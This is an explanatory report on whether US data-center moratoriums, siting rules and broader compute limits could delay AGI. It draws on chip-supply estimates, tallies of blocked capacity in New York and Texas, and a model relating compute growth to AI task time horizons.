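# Data-Center Restrictions and Broader Limits on Computing Power: What It Would Take to Delay AGI

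## What are the two kinds of policy, and why does compute matter to when AGI arrives?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers with their power supply and cooling. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rely on data centers full of AI chips, processors that firms such as Nvidia design for AI work and sell mainly to data centers. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. The computing power these chips supply for developing and running AI is called compute. In recent years, many American towns and counties have paused or banned new data centers, mostly over power bills, water and land. Some people hope these measures will also delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do.

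That hope conflates two kinds of policy with different aims. A siting restriction is a rule on where companies may build data centers, such as a zoning category, a minimum distance from homes, or a local ban. A temporary ban is called a moratorium. A compute-limiting policy is meant to restrict how much compute exists, who holds it, or what they use it for. Export controls on chips are one example, and a legal ceiling on the size of a training run (the computation that produces a model or improves it) would be another. Residents who want a data center kept away from their homes have no particular stake in whether it is built two counties over instead, but that is what matters most to someone who wants less compute in the world.

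Relocation means building capacity elsewhere after one place has blocked it, and the net loss is the blocked capacity minus whatever companies relocate or replace. If a county turns away a campus and the developer finishes it in the next state six months late, the world loses six months of that campus's capacity. A national moratorium has features of both kinds of policy. It is a siting restriction in form, but about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to *AI chips*, a regularly updated set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI. Relocating that much compute would be far harder than moving one campus across a county line, so a national ban might limit compute even if its sponsors weren't thinking about AGI.

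### From chip factory to training run

Designing an AI chip takes a year or longer and produces files that describe the chip's physical layout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The designer sends the files to a chip factory, or fab, which builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips at its fabs in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies two more chokepoints. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that each chip needs, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that etch the finest features. TSMC joins the memory and processor into one package, other firms assemble the packages into servers, and a data center operator installs the servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that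 installation takes weeks or months after delivery, before a developer such as OpenAI can use the chips.

A limit could act on chip production, export, installation or use. Production is the most concentrated stage, so a government with leverage over TSMC, the memory makers or ASML could in principle limit world output. Export controls change who gets the chips without changing total output. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make them. As for use, several governments already attach duties to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer).

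Siting restrictions affect only the installation of chips, which is a weakness if the goal is less compute. TSMC has still made the chips, and their buyer has every reason to install them somewhere else. Most of the money goes to hardware that can be moved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which about $30 billion is for computing hardware and the rest is for land, the building shell, cooling and electrical equipment. When a site is blocked, the scarce resource lost is usually time, along with a large power connection if the developer had secured one.

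### Three uses for the same chips

Developers use their chips to train models, run experiments, and run finished models for customers or inside the company, which is called inference. Experiments test ideas, often on smaller models, before a developer commits to a full training run. The same chips can do all three, so time spent on one use is unavailable for the others.

The leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's share was perhaps 10% to 15%. The rest went to smaller developers, to models for biology or robotics, and to systems such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

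This slack matters a good deal for any estimate of delay, because a leading developer can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by outbidding others. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Until leading developers can no longer increase their share, a shortfall in new data centers probably falls first on the uses that are outbid, which may well be ones with no bearing on AGI, such as advertising systems.

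However, leading developers have their own paying customers to serve. Demand for inference appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer short of chips might cut back its experiments to keep customers, or raise prices and leave the experiments alone. It is hard to predict which it would choose, and the two choices would affect the pace of research quite differently.

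### How compute turns into capability

The direct way to make AI more capable is to use more compute in training. Developers have multiplied the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given time) by about five each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the models have improved with it. The other way is algorithmic progress, which means better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute.

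Researchers often combine computing power and algorithmic progress in a quantity called effective compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms.

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to 10 and call it conservative, since one estimate they cite puts the algorithmic factor nearer 6. Algorithmic progress increases effective compute even when no chips are added. If spending stopped growing but the other two factors kept growing at their current rates, effective compute would still rise 4.5-fold a year.

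The "if" in that last sentence is doubtful because the factors are not independent. Researchers mostly find better methods by trying them. They train small models with and without some change, compare the results, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes, since an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Every trial uses chips, and this experiment compute is separate from the compute needed for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* treats compute as essential both to large-scale training and to the experiments behind further progress. A cut in compute should therefore slow algorithmic progress as well, by an amount that depends on how far researchers can make do with fewer trials. Much of the disagreement among models of delay is about the size of that effect.

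### Stock and flow

The stock is all the AI chips in existence, and the flow is the new ones arriving each quarter. Epoch AI counts both in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. By this measure, chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes a quarter, or 12 million if it takes two quarters. Most of the estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The unit also measures only raw arithmetic. Over one recent year, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, but the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips have better memory and faster links.

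The flow of new compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An older, still-cited figure of seven months is for total capacity since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when the flow grew about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds the signs statistically insignificant and notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to a tenth of all the compute bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

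A building ban touches only the flow. Nobody proposes to empty the data centers already running, and a limit on their use would be a different policy. How much the stock suffers when the flow falls is a matter of arithmetic, if one assumes that the flow has been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips do not wear out, and that today's stock equals 1:

| New chips from today on | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
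|---|---|---|---|
| Flow keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Flow drops by half, then grows as before | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Flow stays at today's level | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Flow stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a policy that halved all new installations worldwide would leave eight times today's compute in three years. If a policy permanently removes a share *c* of the flow and growth otherwise continues, compute falls 9 × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) months behind where it would have been. Removing half delays compute by nine months, and removing 10% delays it by about six weeks. Estimating the resulting delay in AGI requires a further model. The table also shows that, within a few years, ending the growth of the flow reduces compute more than a one-time cut of half.

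Compute would keep growing under a ban on new data centers, for two reasons. Companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data center, so if the ban spares projects already under construction, most of the compute expected over the next two years would still come online. Operators can also add a lot of compute to existing data centers, without using more power, by replacing old chips. Nvidia's B200 chip, released in 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020.

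### Who holds the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, while Chinese companies had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the compute, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from these companies and a few others.

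The chips also sit in relatively few places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice that by January 2028. By late November, Epoch AI covered 99 sites, including 15 in Texas and 7 each in Ohio and Virginia.

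A rule that bound five companies could therefore reach most of the world's AI compute, which is a large part of why compute appeals to people who want to limit AI. But stopping any one site might not matter much. If the world's stock of AI compute has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, it is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 accounts for about 3% of it.

### AGI timelines and what counts as a delay

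An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work in many different fields. It reports that, as of early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models built on compute trends centered on the 2030s. The median answer in a 2023 expert survey was 2047, but that survey used a stricter standard, machines that outperform humans at every task.

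A building ban works slowly, so its effect depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI comes in 2028, developers will most likely reach it with data centers that already exist or are under construction, and a ban starting now would remove little of the compute they need. If it comes in the late 2030s, the reduction in new construction has time to add up, but companies also have time to build elsewhere.

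Changes in forecast dates can't show how long a policy would delay AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of AGI stays the same, which would hide an effect of a few months. Estimating the delay requires running the same model with and without the policy and comparing the results, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

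People disagree about whether delaying AGI is desirable. Supporters want more time for safety research and for governments to prepare. Opponents point out that delay would also postpone cures and economic growth, and that rivals might not slow down. Whichever side is right, assessing these policies requires a standard for how much delay is significant. In the rest of this report, a policy makes a "meaningful dent" if it delays AGI by years, or by months when people can use the time, such as when AI is about to take over most AI research and developers still have safety tests to run. By that standard, the six weeks of compute lost to a 10% cut would normally be too little, even if each lost week of compute delayed AGI by a full week.

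## What have restrictions on data centers near communities stopped?

By early October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). These measures have stopped very little of the construction that companies expect to finish soon. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed each affected project and concluded that local moratoriums will probably delay three, totaling 2.3 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity. It expects 38 GW of data centers to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Other counts of blocked capacity are much higher, mostly because they include projects that had little chance of opening on time, or at all. The biggest uncertainty is Texas, where the state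 itself intervened.

### The tools and who may use them

A city or county with zoning powers divides its land into categories and lists what owners may build in each. It can leave data centers off every list, confine them to industrial land, or require a council vote on each one. It can also set a minimum distance between data centers and the nearest home. These rules push data centers toward emptier land but don't cap the number of data centers that companies build.

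Many measures apply only to data centers above a certain size, which lawmakers usually state in megawatts (MW), or thousandths of a gigawatt. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York, listed 14 state moratorium bills as of June 8. Four set no size threshold, and the other ten set thresholds ranging from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin. The difference hardly matters for delaying AGI, since even a 100 MW threshold would cover the campuses where developers train frontier models. A lower threshold mostly adds ordinary data centers, such as those that host websites and company records.

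Permanent bans are rarer than moratoriums. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Officials mostly wanted time to write development standards. In June, Monterey Park, California, became the first American city whose voters permanently banned data centers, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026).

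Limits on grid connection restrict a data center's electricity supply rather than its use of land. A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires a developer to prove control of its site, pay at least $100,000 for a study of the connection, and accept cuts in supply when the grid is short of power. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), reports that speculative requests for connections slowed after the law took effect. A developer that can't get a connection can sometimes generate its own power on site, usually from gas, and Knuhtsen and colleagues find that a growing number are doing so.

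State law determines which authorities can restrict data centers and how. Local councils generally control zoning, state agencies issue air and water permits, and utility regulators and grid operators control connections. Congress could override all of them with a national moratorium, and a pending proposal would do so. Several state bills on the Rockefeller Institute's list, including those in Georgia and Michigan, would bar local governments from approving data centers.

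A local government that exceeds its legal authority can lose in court or back down before a ruling. Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 to pause new data centers, power plants and large battery projects outside its towns. The developer RCM Hill had spent more than 16 months planning a 1,235-MW campus there and had contracts to buy over 800 acres. It sued, arguing that the county lacked the legal authority to impose the pause. The county then dropped the moratorium and adopted new review requirements, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

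### New York and Maine

New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to any data center that can draw 50 MW or more. Hochul has described the pause as about a year long, but the order has no fixed end date (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It runs until another state agency completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

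The order has large gaps. Projects whose state applications were already complete can go ahead, and so can facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The order also doesn't cover local permits, so a developer can spend the year getting those and lose less than a year. In June the state legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a 20 MW threshold, that would have blocked siting, construction and the start of operations.

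It is hard to say how much capacity New York's pause could affect. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to the state's grid as of May, with more than 8 GW of that joining the queue in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026). But projects in the queue won't necessarily be built. The Rockefeller Institute described five proposals around the state totaling about 1.6 GW. One of them, a 300-MW project in Tonawanda, was already on hold in June because of a backlog at the grid operator. Another, near Syracuse, faced a six-month moratorium from its town. For projects like these, the state's pause overlaps with delays they would have had anyway.

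Maine nearly acted first when its legislature passed LD 307, a bill to pause data centers above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. She supported a temporary moratorium but wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss the episode, saying that Maine has less than 5 MW planned. That figure can't include the Jay project, which presumably exceeded 20 MW, since it needed an exemption. SemiAnalysis leaves out projects it considers unlikely, so its low counts depend partly on its judgment of what would have happened without the restriction.

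Elsewhere, state moratoriums have mostly stalled. At least 15 states have considered one, and the bills in New Hampshire and Wisconsin failed, according to the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business (2026).

### The Texas freeze

Texas has nominally held up much more capacity than New York. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main power grid, and no project could move forward until it was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, withheld notices it had planned to send developers on August 7. The state's utility commission then excused ERCOT from its deadlines, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

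The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-center load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Gov. Abbott's order could delay about 300 large data centers but did not affect many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

The significance of the 49.8 GW depends on how long the pause lasts. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, and DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. ERCOT also said it would approve no large data center until after the November midterm elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. If ERCOT meets its target, developers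 will have waited about four months. That could delay a campus that was ready to connect, but it might make no difference to one still waiting for transformers or financing.

Many of the projects in the Texas queue may never have been serious. In April, before the freeze, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large power users, over 87% of it from data centers. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the queue to be "phantom" data centers that nobody will build. An audit that removes them might even help the real projects behind them in the queue.

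In September, Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits by telling the state's environmental agency, TCEQ, to stop issuing any related to data centers, including those for gas turbines, diesel generators, and storm runoff from construction sites. Some permitting continued anyway. Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, reported that Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had identified at least six runoff permits that it said the agency approved for data centers after the order. TCEQ replied that it had suspended them. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that a wider count by Public Citizen and another group, FracTracker, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order.

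Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, reported that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality was reviewing permits again by November 18. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) described this as the end of the governor's permit directive, which had lasted about two months. The grid audit is a separate order, so restarting environmental reviews doesn't by itself reopen grid approvals.

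### Local pauses and the ballot

Most local measures are short and cover places where nobody was about to build a large AI campus. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, effective immediately, although it had no applications for any. A day earlier, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until June 30, 2027, and the city won't accept rezoning or building applications for data centers before then. Greenwood (2026) reported both decisions in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. In Indiana, Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White counties have moratoriums. None had a data center, and SemiAnalysis knew of no project there beyond an early stage.

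A few pauses apply to places that matter more to the industry. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's best-known cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD. In Memphis, home to Colossus 2, the city council rejected an 18-month moratorium on a 6–6 vote, then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5 on October 20. The pause ends in early March if counted from that date. Colossus 2 was already running when the council voted.

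Counts of these measures vary by source. Scripps News found nearly 500 communities with a moratorium or ban, while Tom's Hardware, less than two weeks later, reported more than 300 moratoriums. The gap probably comes more from differing definitions than from changes between the two reports. The number has grown quickly. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, by the cooling-equipment company Iceotope, lists at least 42 new local bans in the eight weeks to July 29, though Iceotope calls its tracker a working list, not a census.

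Voters have been even more hostile to data centers than councils have. Greenwood cites a tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, that found at least 50 local measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026, 41 of them on the November 3 ballot. By November 4, voters had decided 47 of the 50, and 46 of those results favored tighter control. Some of the 46 imposed new restrictions, while in others voters rejected a proposal that would have encouraged development. The tally doesn't show how many places banned data centers or how much capacity they turned away.

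### Five counts of blocked capacity

Several organizations have tried to measure how much data-center capacity is at risk. Data Center Watch, a research project, tracks local opposition and adds up the value of the affected projects. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported its results for the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported those for the second. Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only cancellations, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Sightline Climate, whose figures appeared in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), compares what companies have announced with what they are building. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates how much planned capacity is "stranded". SemiAnalysis estimates which projects in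 areas with moratoriums will actually open late.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, by announced value | 75 projects worth over $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026; 45 worth $68 billion in the second |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects canceled over local opposition in 2025 | At least 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| Sightline Climate | Capacity due in 2026 with no sign of construction, for any reason | Up to 11 GW |
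| Bernstein | "Stranded" planned capacity | 38 GW, as quoted second-hand |
| SemiAnalysis | Capacity in moratorium areas that will probably open late | 2.3 GW out of 21 GW |

The dollar totals from Data Center Watch are hard to compare with the others. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, the first-quarter total of $130 billion represents about 3 GW. If developers' announced values exclude computing hardware, which is about $30 billion of that cost, the total represents about 9 GW. The same two calculations give 1.5 to 5 GW more for the second quarter, though a project that was blocked or delayed in both quarters might appear twice. The totals also combine canceled projects with projects that are a few months late.

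Local opposition also doesn't explain every delay. Rogelberg's account of the Data Center Watch report also mentions regulatory compliance and the aging power grid. The cause can be unclear even in a single case. A developer withdrew plans for a 250-MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but cited changes in the zoning ordinance as its reason.

Sightline Climate found that about 5 GW of the data-center capacity due in 2026 was under construction and up to 11 GW was not, and it concluded that as many as half of the year's projects could face delays. Shortages of power and grid equipment were a large part of the reason, and the firm was not trying to measure opposition. Its database included only nine canceled projects, and it expected 2026 to beat the previous year's record for new capacity. But headlines based on a version of its American figures, with 12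 GW expected and 5 GW under construction, claimed that half of the country's data centers for 2026 had been canceled.

Bernstein's 38 GW is the largest of these figures and the hardest to trace. It circulates through articles such as an unsigned one in Live in the Future, which presents it as capacity that opposition has frozen in North America. It is probably a worldwide total, because the article gives Bernstein's global pipeline as 338 GW and the stranded share as 11%, which multiply to about 37 GW. Taking 11% of the 50.7 GW that the article gives for North America would yield less than 6 GW. According to the article, the 38 GW also includes projects that will move to friendlier places. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that will open in 2027 is also 38 GW, but the match is a coincidence.

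### How a project gets counted as lost

A developer announces a data center, then secures land and power, gets permits, orders equipment, builds it, and switches it on. It can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering the building. Companies can announce a project at almost no cost, so they announce many more than could ever be switched on. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that American queues for large grid connections total over 1,000 GW.

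They argue that the alarming counts of delayed capacity come from reading announcements as construction schedules. Cloudburst, a Texas project, announced a 1.2-GW campus but planned to open only 50 MW of it in 2026. Some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW as due that year, so if the first phase slips, the delay they record will be 24 times too large. Another Texas developer announced a 400-MW campus that would begin opening in early 2026 while it was still looking for a customer. The project has not progressed since. A tracker based on the announcement would now show 400 MW of delayed capacity, even though no restriction caused the delay.

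Ordinary supply and construction problems often delay data centers too. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing power, expected to have 100 MW at its New Jersey site by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical systems took longer to install than the building shell took to build. The developer Core Scientific blamed delays at a site in Denton, Texas, on weather, construction problems, permits, and a redesign to suit new Nvidia chips.

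In the six months to June 2026, when the headlines were worst, SemiAnalysis changed its forecasts only slightly. It revised the capacity that the largest cloud companies would have built for themselves by the end of the year by about 1%, and its figure for colocation, meaning data centers that developers build and rent to others, by less than 5%. Sightline put the capacity under construction in the whole country at 5 GW, but SemiAnalysis, which checks its forecasts against local filings and satellite images, found more than that at the top two cloud companies alone.

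This is strong evidence against the claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 was canceled, but much weaker evidence about whether restrictions work. A project due to open in late 2026 would have had its permits long before most of the moratoriums began, so a ban on new applications could hardly have affected it. Any effect should appear in 2028 or later, the same period in which SemiAnalysis places the speculative projects it expects to fall through anyway. The firm also has an interest in the dispute, because it sells its forecasts to investors and cloud companies and was defending those forecasts against cheaper rivals.

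The October audit is a better test because it is specifically about projects in places with moratoriums. SemiAnalysis expects about 11% of the roughly 21 GW planned in those places to open late. It found that the other moratoriums tended not to apply to a project's site, to the permits it needed, or at the time it needed them. For example, a county's ban doesn't apply to a campus inside a city that has its own zoning powers, and a six-month pause may expire before a developer needs its next approval. The audit excluded the pause on environmental permits in Texas, the state with the most sites on Epoch AI's list. It also came out before the November votes.

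Heatmap Pro's figure of 4.7 GW for 2025 is larger than the 2.3 GW in the SemiAnalysis audit, but the two don't conflict. Heatmap Pro counted projects canceled at any stage, many of which may have had no equipment or grid connection. SemiAnalysis counted only capacity it had expected to be built. Its approach is more useful for estimating compute, provided it correctly judged which projects were real.

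### What happens to a project after a refusal

None of these figures measures the net loss, because a blocked project may be built elsewhere. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, experienced developers hold land in several places and often withdraw before a formal vote, so that opponents in other counties have no public rejection to cite. They then move to a friendlier jurisdiction, file a modified design, or choose former industrial land or an unincorporated area where they need fewer approvals. These practices also make relocation hard to document, because the company gives no reason when it withdraws and the replacement may be a site it already owned.

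Memphis is a partial example of a project moving across a state line. Residents and environmental groups fought the gas turbines that powered the first Memphis data center of xAI, now part of SpaceXAI. For its second, Colossus 2, the company put turbines a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different state's air regulator. Only the turbines, the part that had run into difficulty, went to Mississippi. Nobody had refused the data center itself, and its chips stayed in Tennessee. Colossus 2 still became the largest AI data center in the world.

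Whether a refusal reduces total data-center capacity depends on what is scarce. If developers have many more sites than they can equip, they can replace a blocked site with another. Manufacturers of transformers and other heavy electrical equipment have orders for three to four years ahead, and when one buyer drops out, the next in line takes the slot, so the equipment still ends up in a data center. But a county that turns away a site with a large power connection already secured may cause a real loss, because a new connection can take seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas. Most refusals so far seem to have hit projects that had not yet secured power.

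### Where the largest campuses are

Some of the biggest AI campuses are in cities and others are in rural areas. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, while Meta's Hyperion is being built in a sparsely populated part of northeastern Louisiana. Any count of how many are "near" dense population depends on the distance and density one picks. But a campus of a gigawatt or more usually needs a lot of land, which tends to push it to the edge of a city or well beyond. The 1,235-MW project in Hill County was to occupy more than 800 acres outside any town. Rules that protect dense neighborhoods will therefore not cover many of the campuses that matter most for AGI, unless rural counties adopt them too.

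According to the Rockefeller Institute, only one of the 14 state bills it lists, Wisconsin's, would have stopped existing data centers from running, and that bill failed.

However, opponents have defeated at least one planned campus that would have been among the largest. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia was a $100 billion plan covering 2,100 acres. According to Live in the Future, it is now dead because one of its developers, QTS, gave up its final appeal. Another developer, Compass, also withdrew. Knuhtsen and colleagues count Compass's project among those with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid, so the withdrawal did not lower their forecast for 2026. It may still have reduced capacity in the 2030s.

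Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is the clearest case of a well-funded AI campus being delayed by years. STACK is developing it for Oracle as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The developers planned two gas-fired power plants on the site and asked for a pollution limit on each just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators calculated that one of the plants could emit up to 521 tons a year. They also received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and proposed cleaner fuel cells.

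The fuel cells still needed gas, and the only planned supply was a new pipeline. The state's land office refused to let it cross state land, and federal staff objected that it lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. In May, federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. The pipeline would carry enough gas to generate more than 2 GW, so this one campus accounts for about as much delayed capacity as SemiAnalysis attributes to all the local moratoriums in its October audit. Local opposition slowed every step, but the need for an air permit and a pipeline route stopped the project. Neither obstacle came from a rule about where companies may build data centers.

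## How much does AI progress slow when compute grows more slowly?

Local restrictions have so far removed too little compute to visibly affect AI progress, so estimating the effect of a larger cut requires a model. Two models give usable numbers. In both, a lasting halt in compute growth would delay AI by years, but in one of them the delay shrinks from nine years to one if the halt comes two years later. Both also assume that AI labor can replace compute in research only to a limited degree or not at all. Developments in 2026 test that assumption.

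### Progress in proportion to compute

An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

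Their model has two equations. One relates time horizon, *Y*, to training compute, *C*, and to a multiplier for the quality of algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The product *A* × *C* is effective compute, and *F* can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is experiment compute. A larger λ means additional experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate as methods improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with the number of researchers in place of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out because they think compute is plausibly the main bottleneck, and because this simplifies the math.

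Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, this ratio settles at a constant value, because it falls if *A* grows too fast and rises if *A* grows too slowly. The ratio is constant only when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*, so in the long run the speed of algorithmic progress depends on how fast experiment compute grows, not on how much of it there is.

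Growth in time horizon equals growth in effective compute multiplied by ε, the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as the total, *g*:

growth of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, *g* and the growth of *Y* were both roughly constant, so ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. These values make the multiplier on *g* about 0.9, so time horizon grows almost as fast as compute.

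For example, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 14. Going from day-long tasks to month-long ones (about 21 working days) requires 4.4 doublings, which would take about five years instead of two and a half.

A one-time loss of compute delays AI progress much less than a lasting slowdown in compute growth. If a policy puts compute nine months behind its previous path but doesn't change the growth rate, time horizon also falls about nine months behind and stays there. If a policy lowers the growth rate, the delay keeps growing. If compute stops growing altogether, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

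### How well the model fits

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models that differ in training compute but not in methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes that their developers trained in nearly the same way. If ε is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, which gave them 30 data points. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

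The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had less data than was ideal for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced equally accurate predictions of text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

The result is decent evidence that more training compute raises time horizon at a steady rate when methods stay the same. Because every model in a family uses the same methods, it provides no evidence about how methods improve, which is the part of the theory that critics are most likely to dispute. The paper does not present the test as decisive either. Its framework implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, in line with earlier estimates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

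A curve with diminishing returns to compute fits slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, each further gain requires more compute than the last, so a compute slowdown delays progress more. AI would reach week-long tasks seven years late, rather than two years late under the straight line.

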